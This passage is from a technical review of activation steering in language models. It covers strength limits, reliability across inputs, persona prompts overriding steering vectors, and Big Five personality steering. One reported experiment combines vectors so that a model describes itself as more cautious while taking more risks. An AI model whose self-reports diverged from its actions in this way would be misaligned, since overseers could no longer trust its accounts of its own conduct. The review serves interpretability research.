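When αv is very long, it dominates the rescaled activations and leaves little of the prompt's contribution, an effect that the simplified model omits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed what happens in a real transformer when a researcher adds αv at every token and keeps raising α. They proved that the later layers can't offset αv, because they also rescale their inputs and so add only a limited amount. In the limit, the scores depend on v alone, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next word whatever the user asked. This is why cross-entropy levels off at large strengths instead of growing indefinitely.

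If a steering vector were made strong enough, any persona prompt would stop affecting the output, but the model would also stop answering the question. A prompt can override steering only at strengths where the model still writes coherent text.

Breakdown starts well before that limit, and the length of the activation contributes to it. Adding αv changes both the direction and the length of the activation h. Suppose h has length 100 and is at right angles to v, which has length 1. The cosine of the angle between the steered activation and v measures how closely they align, with 1 meaning the same direction. At α = 50, the cosine is 0.45 and the activation is 12% longer. At α = 100, the cosine is 0.71 and the activation is 41% longer than it was originally. At α = 200, the cosine is only 0.89, but the activation is more than twice its original length. Each further unit of strength turns the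 activation less, which is another reason the response flattens.

Some methods rotate the activation towards v without letting it grow, to try to preserve the text's quality. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this idea on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from an activation's direction almost as well as from the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. Length still mattered for fluency, which they measured by perplexity. When they rotated activations strongly, to a cosine of 0.7, letting them grow by 20% always gave the lowest perplexity. At high strengths, a modest increase in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect, so growth in length can't be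 the main cause of the damage at these strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva guess that forcing a strong concept into an activation of fixed length leaves too little room for the other information it has to carry.

### The usable range

Steering is usable only up to the strength at which the text stops being coherent, and researchers must decide how much damage to the text they will accept below that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which a few tokens dominate the output or the prompt no longer affects it, then searching below that strength for the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

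Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applies a similar rule with a limit on lost ability. He steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, in both directions. For each behaviour in each model, he picked the layer where steering had the largest combined effect in the two directions. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, he considered only strengths that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three tests of knowledge and common sense, and chose the one with the largest effect. After fixing these choices, he tested them on new questions.

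The steering effect carried over almost perfectly. The average change in the probability of the target answer was 12.5 percentage points on the questions he used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect. The limits on lost ability were harder to keep:

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any usable strength | Of these, passed on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
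| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

To pass, a setting had to keep both its steering effect and the protected abilities. Raj notes that the 1-point budget may be too strict for the number of test questions, because he required the statistical lower bound, not just the average, to stay within it. Steering also harmed abilities the budget did not cover. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by an average of 10 points. The maths result is rough, since he used only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

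Effects on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free text. A judge model scored written answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For flattery, the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For making up facts, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score. In a few cases, Llama 3.1 kept writing until it hit the limit of 4,096 tokens. A range of steering strengths that works on multiple-choice questions may therefore be too wide for essays or conversations.

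### Comparing strengths between papers

Papers usually state α in raw units, which depend on the size of the model's activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured this at one layer in each of three models. It steered with directions of length one, so α was the length of the added vector.

| Model family | Average activation length | Largest α used | Relative strength |
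| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

The largest α for Qwen was 100 times the largest for Llama, but only about twice as strong relative to the activations. The strength of a coefficient can also vary between layers of the same model. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found typical activation lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients, scaled by these lengths, steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that larger models have longer activations, so the same raw α is weaker in them.

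The remedy is to report relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation:

relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of h)

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the steering vector to a set fraction of each token's own activation length, so the relative strength is the same at every token, layer and model. When researchers divide α by an average activation length instead, the relative strength depends on which tokens they average. In the Qwen model, activation length averaged 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the generated text, so an α of 1,000 was 63% of the first average and 119% of the second.

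Setting strength relative to the size of the activations equalises the relative size of the change, but not its effect. In the vision-language model of *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations at the steered layers had average lengths of 244 to 391, while the raw difference between fearful and neutral inputs had a length of 33 to 59. A vector added at a relative strength of 1 would have been about seven times as long as that difference, and the paper scaled its vectors differently to avoid degenerate text. A strength such as the limit of 0.4 in Frising and Balcells' study of the Big Five is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the vectors, the size of the activations and the number of steered layers.

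### One vector for four tasks

All of this assumes that a vector represents one behaviour and that α controls how strongly the model shows it. Hewitt tested this idea and a related one, both of which the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah had described in 2024. Under "intensity as scaling", a longer vector represents more of the same concept. Under "composition as addition", the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together.

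In his first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find the four-task vector. At each of its four strengths, the vector steered an ordinary language model towards only one of the four tasks. One task was to write in a negative tone, for instance about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The training raised the probability of the desired responses and penalised needless changes to the model's other output.

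In his second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task. If adding vectors combined their effects, the sum would have produced both of the original behaviours.

Hewitt concludes that networks process these directions in a highly non-linear way. That may be true of his vectors, but competition between possible outputs can produce similar patterns even when every score is linear in α. In the table for "The evening was", one vector makes "pleasant" the most likely word at α = 4 and "ecstatic" at α = 6. Adding two vectors can also produce an answer that neither produces alone. Suppose answers A, B and C start with equal scores. One vector adds 10 to A and 7 to C, and another adds 10 to B and 7 to C. The first vector alone makes the model choose A, and the second makes it choose B. Their sum adds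 10 to A, 10 to B and 14 to C, so the model chooses C.

Treating steering strength as a volume control is therefore most reliable for the log-odds between two fixed answers. It is much less reliable for free text, where other outputs can become the most likely ones as α rises. Raj's results are consistent with this, because steering that worked on multiple-choice questions sometimes failed or had the opposite effect in written answers.

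Hewitt's experiments show that a vector can break the linear rule, though he grants that some directions may follow it. Xu and colleagues saw a nearly straight line at small strengths in two models, both for optimised vectors and for differences in means. This is modest evidence, because any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. The S-shaped curves in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* are more informative, because a linear shift in log-odds described them across a range wide enough to change the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) accepts that result for concepts with linear representations, but describes the effect of steering on other concepts as less clear. The only way to find out how a new vector behaves is to measure the log-odds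 at several strengths and read what the model writes at each.

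## How reliable steering is when no persona is prescribed

To tell whether a persona prompt caused a steering failure, a researcher needs to know how often the same vector fails without one. The average effect isn't enough to show this, because it can be positive even when many answers move the wrong way. If seven of ten questionnaire items shift by 1 towards a trait and three shift by 1 away from it, the average shift is still 0.4 towards it.

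### Variation between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this spread in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-answer questions on subjects such as openness, power-seeking and a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset, they made a difference-in-means vector and added it at one middle layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, both long since superseded. They varied the strength α from −1.5 to 1.5, where 1 is the raw difference between the two averages.

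They measured the log-odds of the two answers at each strength and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, corresponds to k in the S-shaped curve. A reliable vector would have a positive slope on every question. In every dataset, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, the vector pushed almost half the answers in the wrong direction.

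The format of the answers explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data used to make the vectors, so that the desired answer was equally often A or B, and equally often "Yes" or "No". The models were still easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had one label than when it had the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. This bias changes the slope k, so a researcher can't subtract it as they could an ordinary preference for answering "A", which adds a constant to the starting log-odds z. In many datasets, answer format left most of the variation unexplained.

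Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the datasets where steering worked worst and nearly always chose the same layer as before, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the poor results either. The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were also largely easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

### Changing the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector made under one prompt works under another. They added a one-sentence persona prompt to the system prompt or the user's message to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Examples include "You believe you are being watched by humans" and a statement that the model was low in openness.

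Most vectors that worked under the original prompt kept working when the prompt changed. Across datasets, the slopes under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, the slopes were smaller after the change, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors also transferred less well to prompts that changed the model's unsteered answers more. The correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but the pattern is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do. A one-sentence instruction evidently weakens steering somewhat but does not cancel it.

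### Two geometric predictors

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the activations used to build the vectors. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, with α = 1 in units of the raw difference. Steering moved the log-odds the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also be wrong about half the time.

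Each training question gives two activations, one with the answer that shows the behaviour and one with the other answer. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference for each question, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector.

Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but in the second pair the larger components cancel out, so the average is a poor match for either question.

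Braun (2025) measured this cancellation in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and below 0.25 in the second.

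The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of activation. Braun and colleagues project all the activations onto the line through the two averages and compute

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / √(½ × (variance with the behaviour + variance without it))

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Datasets with higher directional agreement or a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

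More data would not have fixed the weak vectors, because for most datasets about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500, and Braun used 250. He also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none made steering reliable. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet 29% to 43% of answers moved the wrong way with every kind of prompt. That share was between 9.5% and 22.5% in the six most steerable datasets and around half in the six least steerable.

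Prompts with instructions or examples raised directional agreement without making steering more reliable, probably because an instruction to show a behaviour changes the activations in much the same way before every question. Agreement therefore helps to rank behaviours, but raising it does not improve steering. Braun says that his evidence is correlational and comes from one model. He suspects that high agreement, clear separation and reliable steering all result from the model representing a behaviour along a single direction.

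### Traits, characters and public figures

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether a vector can make a model talk like a particular person, which multiple-choice questions can't show. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one, they made a difference-in-means vector from prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and added it at layer 15. They compared the results with telling the model "You are" followed by a description. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

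| Category | Example | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for traits, but much worse than prompting for characters. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can change a model's disposition, such as how it speaks, but can't supply the facts that make up an identity.

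The way steering works makes this plausible. To answer as Marie Curie, a model must make "radium" likely when the question is about her discoveries and "Warsaw" when it is about her birthplace. A constant vector can't by itself favour the right answer to each question, so the later layers would have to process it as a representation of Curie and retrieve the relevant facts. A prompt makes that much easier, because every new token can attend to her name and combine it with the question.

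Steering's three-point lead on personality traits matters little if the steered answers are often irrelevant to the question. Averaged over all behaviours, they scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and 49.3 for coherence, against about 88.

The ranking of the categories in the table is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on the steering strength. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 in a separate experiment, persona archetypes reached some of the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower. Public figures did worst in both experiments, so the evidence that steering works poorly is stronger for them than for archetypes such as pirates. The study used one layer throughout, and the judge may have given higher scores to exaggerated portrayals.

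Bas and Novak also report that the separation between the two groups of activations did not predict success, with a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours. They measured separation as the gap between the group averages, while the d′ used by Braun and colleagues divides that gap by the spread within each group. The two findings need not contradict each other, because a large gap is of little use when the spread within the groups is even larger.

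A character description like the one based on Tony Soprano falls between a trait and a public figure. It contains no name or biography, but it combines several traits with particular loyalties and habits. It would be difficult to reproduce all of that with one vector. Raising a single trait score on a questionnaire is much easier, and steering usually does it well. If steering fails at this easier task when the prompt contains a description, missing knowledge is a poor explanation.

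### New tasks and several vectors at once

The obvious way to build a richer character is to add several vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tried this with 36 writing-style vectors in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made the vectors with the persona-vector pipeline and tuned each one's layer and strength, requiring an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.

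Even with this tuning, some vectors produced almost none of the intended style or made the text incoherent. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues note that the easy styles resemble what the models already write and affect the whole text. Constant steering is poorly suited to rhyme, which matters mostly at the ends of lines.

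They had made and tuned the vectors on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. When they moved them to writing summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, more often in summaries. A few became stronger, including the style of a tweet. The size of these changes is uncertain because the two settings used different judge models and scoring scales. For two vectors at once, Subbiah and colleagues kept the original questions and judge, so that comparison is cleaner. They tried five ways of combining the vectors, and all of them lost expression:

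| Model and method | Average trait score | Change from one vector | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, average of unit-length vectors at layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, overlap between the vectors removed | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, average of unit-length vectors at layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

One trait often dominated the other. When they combined four vectors for summaries and emails, most methods left no trace of the requested styles.

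Some of this loss comes from averaging. If a researcher averages n unit-length vectors at right angles to one another and multiplies the result by a fixed α, each vector is added at a strength of only α/n. With four vectors, each has a quarter of the strength it would have alone. The length of the combined vector also shrinks, to α/√n, which fits the finding that coherence under this method rose as the number of vectors grew. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that α would have to increase with each added trait. But the methods that kept each vector closer to its tuned strength mostly produced incoherent text, so raising α would probably replace weak steering with incoherence.

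### Diagnosing a failed vector

A low trait score doesn't show why a vector failed. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test to run before steering. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which token the model would pick if it stopped there. Billa counts how often that token is correct.

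The test covered 24 sets of questions with two possible one-word answers, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia. Across five models, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from sets where both the accuracy and the steering effect are near zero. Among sets with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the two largest.

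The direct effect of a steering vector on the scores explains this. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa applied the scoring step to the vector for continents, and the target word ranked third in the whole vocabulary. Steering raised its probability by 0.20. For odd and even numbers, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target word, and steering raised its probability by less than 0.01. The accuracy of trained classifiers did not predict where steering would fail. In Billa's larger sets of questions, they separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

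Billa distinguishes three situations based on these results. If even a small trained network can't recover the answer from the activations, he says that no steering method can work at that layer. If the network recovers the answer but the logit lens doesn't, a difference in means will fail, though more complex methods may succeed. If the logit lens recovers it, a difference in means should work. The first claim goes further than the evidence, since Billa tested only differences in means. A directly optimised vector could exploit whatever the later layers respond to, even if the concept isn't present yet.

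He also grouped the individual prompts on which steering failed. The ranges below cover three kinds of factual question:

| Failure | Share of failures | What the activations look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation lies on the opposite side from the target |
| Near miss | 10–35% | Nothing distinguishes it from a success, and the correct token ranks second to fifth |
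| Unstable layer | 10–27% | Later layers greatly amplify any small disturbance |
| Low engagement | about 10% | The activation hardly responds to disturbances and contains little of the concept |

A researcher who records only the chosen answers on a personality test would count steering that almost changed an answer as having no effect. Billa attributes the cases where steering moves the model in the wrong direction to gaps in its knowledge. A persona prompt could produce the same pattern in a model without such gaps by moving the activation away from the trait.

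This evidence all comes from tasks with one-word factual answers. Researchers usually add personality vectors at middle layers, where the logit lens recovered nothing in Billa's factual tasks. The vectors often work there because later layers turn the trait into words. In his own refusal test on a small Llama model, a vector also worked from the middle layers onwards, but he predicted its success from how well it separated harmful from harmless requests, without using the logit lens. For personality traits, separation is probably a better guide than the logit lens to whether steering will work.

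### Self-description and conduct

A vector can also pass all these checks and still change less than it seems to. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four open models while the models either filled in questionnaires about their attitude to risk or made choices in risk-taking tasks. They applied each vector at the same strength in both settings. They ran the questionnaires and tasks in separate conversations, so an answer to one could not influence the other.

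Some of the vectors came from character descriptions, either of risk-takers or of Big Five profiles that never mention risk. These vectors shifted the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 combinations of model, vector and questionnaire. On the tasks, they had a larger effect than random vectors in 0 of 40 combinations.

By contrast, vectors made from the models' own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, typically by 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects, but left the questionnaire answers within the range produced by random vectors. Only vectors made from instructions about the task changed both behaviour and answers, and only weakly. Much of their effect on behaviour came from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions linked to superficial cues, mostly words for quantities, these vectors kept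 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors made from choices.

Such a split is possible because the slope k depends on what the model is reading. The same vector can have a steep slope on a questionnaire and a slope near zero, or of the opposite sign, in a task. A vector made from descriptions captures how text about a bold person differs from text about a cautious one, which bears directly on whether the model agrees with a sentence such as "I enjoy taking risks". Whether it takes a particular gamble can depend on other computations, about the stakes and the odds, which the vector may not affect.

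Kocielnik and colleagues then combined one vector that moved behaviour with one that moved self-description. When the vectors' signs matched, behaviour and self-description changed together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-description vector, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, up from 8.5%. They could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

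The gap between words and actions may be especially large for risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues chose this trait because the link between the two was already known to be weak. Han and colleagues had found in 2025 that persona prompts changed how models rated their own self-regulation but not how much risk they took in a card game. Frey and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in people: risk questionnaires agree with one another but only weakly with behaviour in risky tasks. The gap might be smaller for a trait such as extraversion, which consists largely of how someone talks.

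A personality questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself. Steering may raise the model's extraversion score without changing its behavior. The vector may also still affect choices the questionnaire doesn't cover, even when a persona prompt keeps the score where it was. Testing for these effects requires a task in which the model has to act.

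## The experiment in which a character description cancelled steering

In a December 2025 study, Frising and Balcells also measured how Llama 3.3 70B describes itself by having it choose the statements about extraversion that fit it best. Steering could reverse its choices, but not when the system prompt described an extrovert.

### Scores and descriptions for 406 characters

Their method required many personalities with known trait scores. Surveying hundreds of people would have been expensive, so they had the model answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Hamlet and Homer Simpson. For each character, the model rated 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and briefly explained each rating. Ten statements measured each of the Big Five traits, with emotional stability in place of its opposite, neuroticism. The ratings gave every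 character five trait scores, and the explanations served as the character's description.

The descriptions mix traits more than the scores suggest. As Tony Soprano, the model agreed that he was the life of the party but disagreed that he felt comfortable around people. The characters are also easy to recognise from the descriptions, which don't name them. When Frising and Balcells showed ChatGPT-5 Soprano's description, its first guess was Soprano, with a stated confidence of 95%. It did equally well with Lady Mary Crawley from *Downton Abbey*. A description can therefore lead a model to use other information about the character from its training, as well as the traits in the text.

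They then put the descriptions in the system prompt and gave the model ten everyday instructions. Some, such as describing a difficult decision, left room for personality, while others, such as naming the primary colours, left very little. At each layer they recorded the activation at the last prompt token, the average activation over the whole prompt and the average activation over the generated answer.

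Before fitting the regression directions, the researchers averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, so that individual differences would cancel out. They found that this stabilised the fit, but it left few data points. Each score is the sum of ten ratings from 1 to 5, so only 41 scores are possible. Even with a separate point for each of the ten instructions, there are at most 410 points, while each activation in this model has 8,192 entries. Many vectors can then fit the scores exactly, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model uses the fitted direction.

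The directions worked well as probes on new material. For each trait, they separated adjectives that describe high scorers from those that describe low scorers, most clearly in the middle to late layers. The directions for different traits were nearly at right angles. For comparison, Frising and Balcells computed the direction along which the activations varied most, without using the trait scores.

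### Choosing five statements out of ten

They steered the model by adding αv to the last prompt token at every layer, with a separate v for each layer. The output turned into gibberish when α went beyond about 0.4 in either direction, so they treated −0.4 to 0.4, in raw units, as the usable range.

The forced-choice test listed five extraverted statements, such as "I am the life of the party", and five introverted ones, such as "I don't talk a lot". The model had to pick the five that best fitted its persona. Half the statements came from the questionnaire used for the trait scores, and the rest were new.

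Without a description, the result depended on which activations they had used to make the vector:

| Source of the vector | Effect on the choices as α increased |
| --- | --- |
| Average over the prompt | Steady shift from introverted to extraverted statements |
| Average over the generated answer | More gradual shift, but less reliable |
| Last prompt token | Incomplete shift, with the shares levelling off near 0.6 and 0.4 |
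| Direction of greatest variation | No systematic effect |

The extraverted share shifted in steps, because replacing one introverted statement with an extraverted one raises it by a fifth. The steps were unevenly spaced, as expected if each statement has its own threshold.

Frising and Balcells then added the description of an extroverted person to the system prompt and repeated the test with the two vectors in the top rows. The description overrode both vectors, because the model kept choosing statements that matched the description over the whole usable range of α.

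The steering vectors came from activations recorded with character descriptions in the system prompt. They failed in the setting most similar to that one, so an unfamiliar kind of prompt doesn't explain the failure.

### Weak effects on open-ended answers

When the model wrote freely, Frising and Balcells saw little effect from the same vectors. They tried factual questions, a complaint from a dissatisfied customer and a request to describe a difficult decision, and judged the answers by reading them, without scoring them.

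The published examples consist of one answer about a difficult decision at each of five strengths. At α = −0.25, the narrator advises a boss against a new project. At α = 0.25, the narrator calls the episode "a story I love sharing with you" and leaves a new boyfriend for a few months of work in another city. The second answer is perhaps a little warmer, but with one sample per strength, the difference could easily be due to chance. The examples at −0.5 and 0.5 are still readable, so the limit of 0.4 is only approximate.

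Frising and Balcells suggest that personality may show only subtly in such answers, or that the scenario itself may override the vector, much as the character description did. Later work suggests a simpler explanation, that they added the vector at a single token.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered all five traits in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In open-ended questions, they described a situation, such as children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, and asked the model what it would do. They added the vector at every generated token, or at every second, third or fourth one. Steering at every token had the strongest overall effect in all the models they analysed, followed by steering at every second token. Frising and Balcells directly steered only the first word of a long answer.

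The texts used to make the vectors may also matter. Blas and colleagues computed one difference in means from activations recorded while the model gave statements such as "I like to see the best in others" as its own answers. They computed another from its one-word answers, "Yes" or "No", when asked whether such statements described it. In the open-ended tests, the vector from full statements had the strongest effect, or tied for it, in 89.5% of comparisons. The vector from one-word answers did so in only 1.2%, about the same as the four kinds of probe direction fitted to the same answers. The choice of recordings evidently mattered much more here than the choice between a probe and a difference in means.

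Some of the recordings used for the December 2025 vectors came from answers in which personality hardly mattered, such as lists of primary colours or random words. Regression may therefore not be the only reason those vectors were weak.

### Do instructions outrank vectors?

Frising and Balcells found that steering was easier to override than a prompt, the opposite of what they had hoped. They suggest "a hierarchy where natural language instructions dominate activation-space interventions". They also consider that a steering vector averaged over hundreds of characters may not correspond to any personality the model can adopt, and that a trait may need several dimensions or a curved path instead of one straight line.

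Problems of this kind could weaken a vector in every prompt, but they don't explain why it worked without the description and failed with it. A hierarchy that ranks instructions above vectors fits that contrast better, but so far it mostly restates the result, because the experiment did not identify anything in the model that produces such a ranking. The description may have affected the answers more strongly than the vector did, or it may have affected parts of the computation that the vector did not reach. In either case, a stronger or better-placed vector could still override the description, whereas under a strict hierarchy no vector could do so while the model still wrote coherent text.

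There is some evidence that text in the prompt doesn't always override steering. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a personality trait occasionally makes it worse at following instructions. Steering towards low openness, for instance, could make it refuse to interact at all, whatever the prompt requested. These are isolated cases, and an ordinary request is easier to override than a detailed character description.

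### The limits of the forced-choice test

The prompt described an extrovert, so only the negative steering strengths (α between −0.4 and 0) pushed against the description and could reveal an override. The other half were positive and pushed the model toward extraverted statements. The model was already picking those statements, so it had no room to pick more of them.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, provide a good illustration of such a ceiling. They made vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait using the persona-vector pipeline and added them at one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In their units, an α of 1 adds the raw difference in means. A language model scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait, from 0 to 100:

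| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The "dependable" vector lowers the score by almost 25 points at α = −1, but anyone who tried only positive strengths would conclude that it does nothing. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar ceiling for openness, which is already high in models before any steering. In the bottom row, self-interest had plenty of room to rise but rose very little, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. A vector can therefore have little effect even when no character description opposes it.

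The negative strengths are a fairer test, but counting the chosen statements misses any shift too small to change a choice. Frising and Balcells showed that the choices stayed the same, though the probabilities behind them may still have shifted.

The choice of injection site also gave the description an advantage. The model had to write out five choices and could draw on the description at every word, but the vector acted directly only on the first word. A description of this kind also takes up far more positions than the vector did, since Tony Soprano's 50 explanations run to roughly 2,000 words. Injecting the vector at a single position reversed the choices when there was no competing description, but that may be too weak to override a long text.

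A control description of the same length on an unrelated topic, such as tidiness, would have shown whether the vector stopped working because of the description's extraversion or because of the added text in general. Testing an introverted description with positive steering strengths would have been just as useful, because it would have shown whether the override works in both directions.

The published comparison covers one trait, one model and a description of one extroverted person. It shows that a description can cancel the visible effect of a vector that otherwise works, but it is too little evidence for Frising and Balcells's more general statement that explicit personality cues "consistently override steering vectors". Extraversion may also be an easy trait for a description to control, since the test statements closely resemble the sentences in the descriptions.

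### Other Big Five studies

More recent work on Big Five steering has mostly left this conflict alone. None of the four 2026 studies below set a vector against a contrary character description in its main experiments:

| Study | Models | Personality text in the prompt during the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | Description of an extrovert, which negative strengths opposed |
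| Blas and colleagues | 14 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | None, or a trait description that agreed with the vector |
| Feng and colleagues | Seven models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | None, or a role profile with vectors chosen to suit the scene |
| *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* | Three models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | None |
| Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* | Two models, 8 billion parameters each | None |

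Frising and Balcells left open whether prompts and vectors can work together. The study by Blas and colleagues comes closest to addressing that question. They combined Personality Prompting, an established method that gives the model a generated description of a trait, with the best vector they had found for the same trait and direction. GPT-5.1 scored the answers to the open-ended questions.

Combining the prompt and the vector worked better than using either alone in 13 of the 14 models. It improved on the prompt by 5.6% to 21.9% and on the vector by 3.3% to 26.7%. The exception was the smallest Gemma model, for which almost no vector worked. The vector still strengthened the trait when it agreed with the prompt, so a personality description in the prompt doesn't switch steering off.

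However, their conditions were much more favourable to the vector. They steered at every generated token and searched each layer for the strength with the largest effect. They kept raising α until the text failed a fluency test, such as average fluency falling below 95% of its unsteered level. An α of 1 is half the distance between the two average activations. Their answers were also short, at no more than 64 tokens.

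The thorough search probably affected the result. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* had found that prompting beat steering on the Big Five. Blas and colleagues largely followed its method but searched many more strengths, and their vectors beat the prompt in 11 of the 14 models. A comparison between a prompt and a vector can depend on how thoroughly researchers search for a good vector. Frising and Balcells tested strengths up to the point where the output became gibberish, but only for vectors added at the last prompt token.

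Feng and colleagues also steered models that had a persona in the prompt. In their dialogue benchmark, a profile describes a character, such as the food truck owner Marcus Johnson, whose mood changes from scene to scene. Before each reply, the model itself predicts how far to raise or lower each trait to suit the scene. When Johnson is supposed to feel overwhelmed, the unsteered model writes a polite reply about "dealing with a bit of a crunch". When steering lowers conscientiousness, the reply becomes a complaint about the broken generator and the health inspector.

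A judge model preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the steered model. The vectors had a visible effect despite the profile, but they helped the model play Johnson as the scene required. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when a vector steers the model away from the character.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* used a neutral questionnaire prompt and added its vectors at every generated token. Steering three traits at once in Llama 3 8B raised extraversion from 3.5 to 4.2 and neuroticism from 2.9 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and lowered agreeableness from 4.0 to 2.6. The paper cites Frising and Balcells as evidence that chaining several independently trained vectors makes a model incoherent, but their study didn't test this. Its negative result concerns one trait vector and a description in the prompt.

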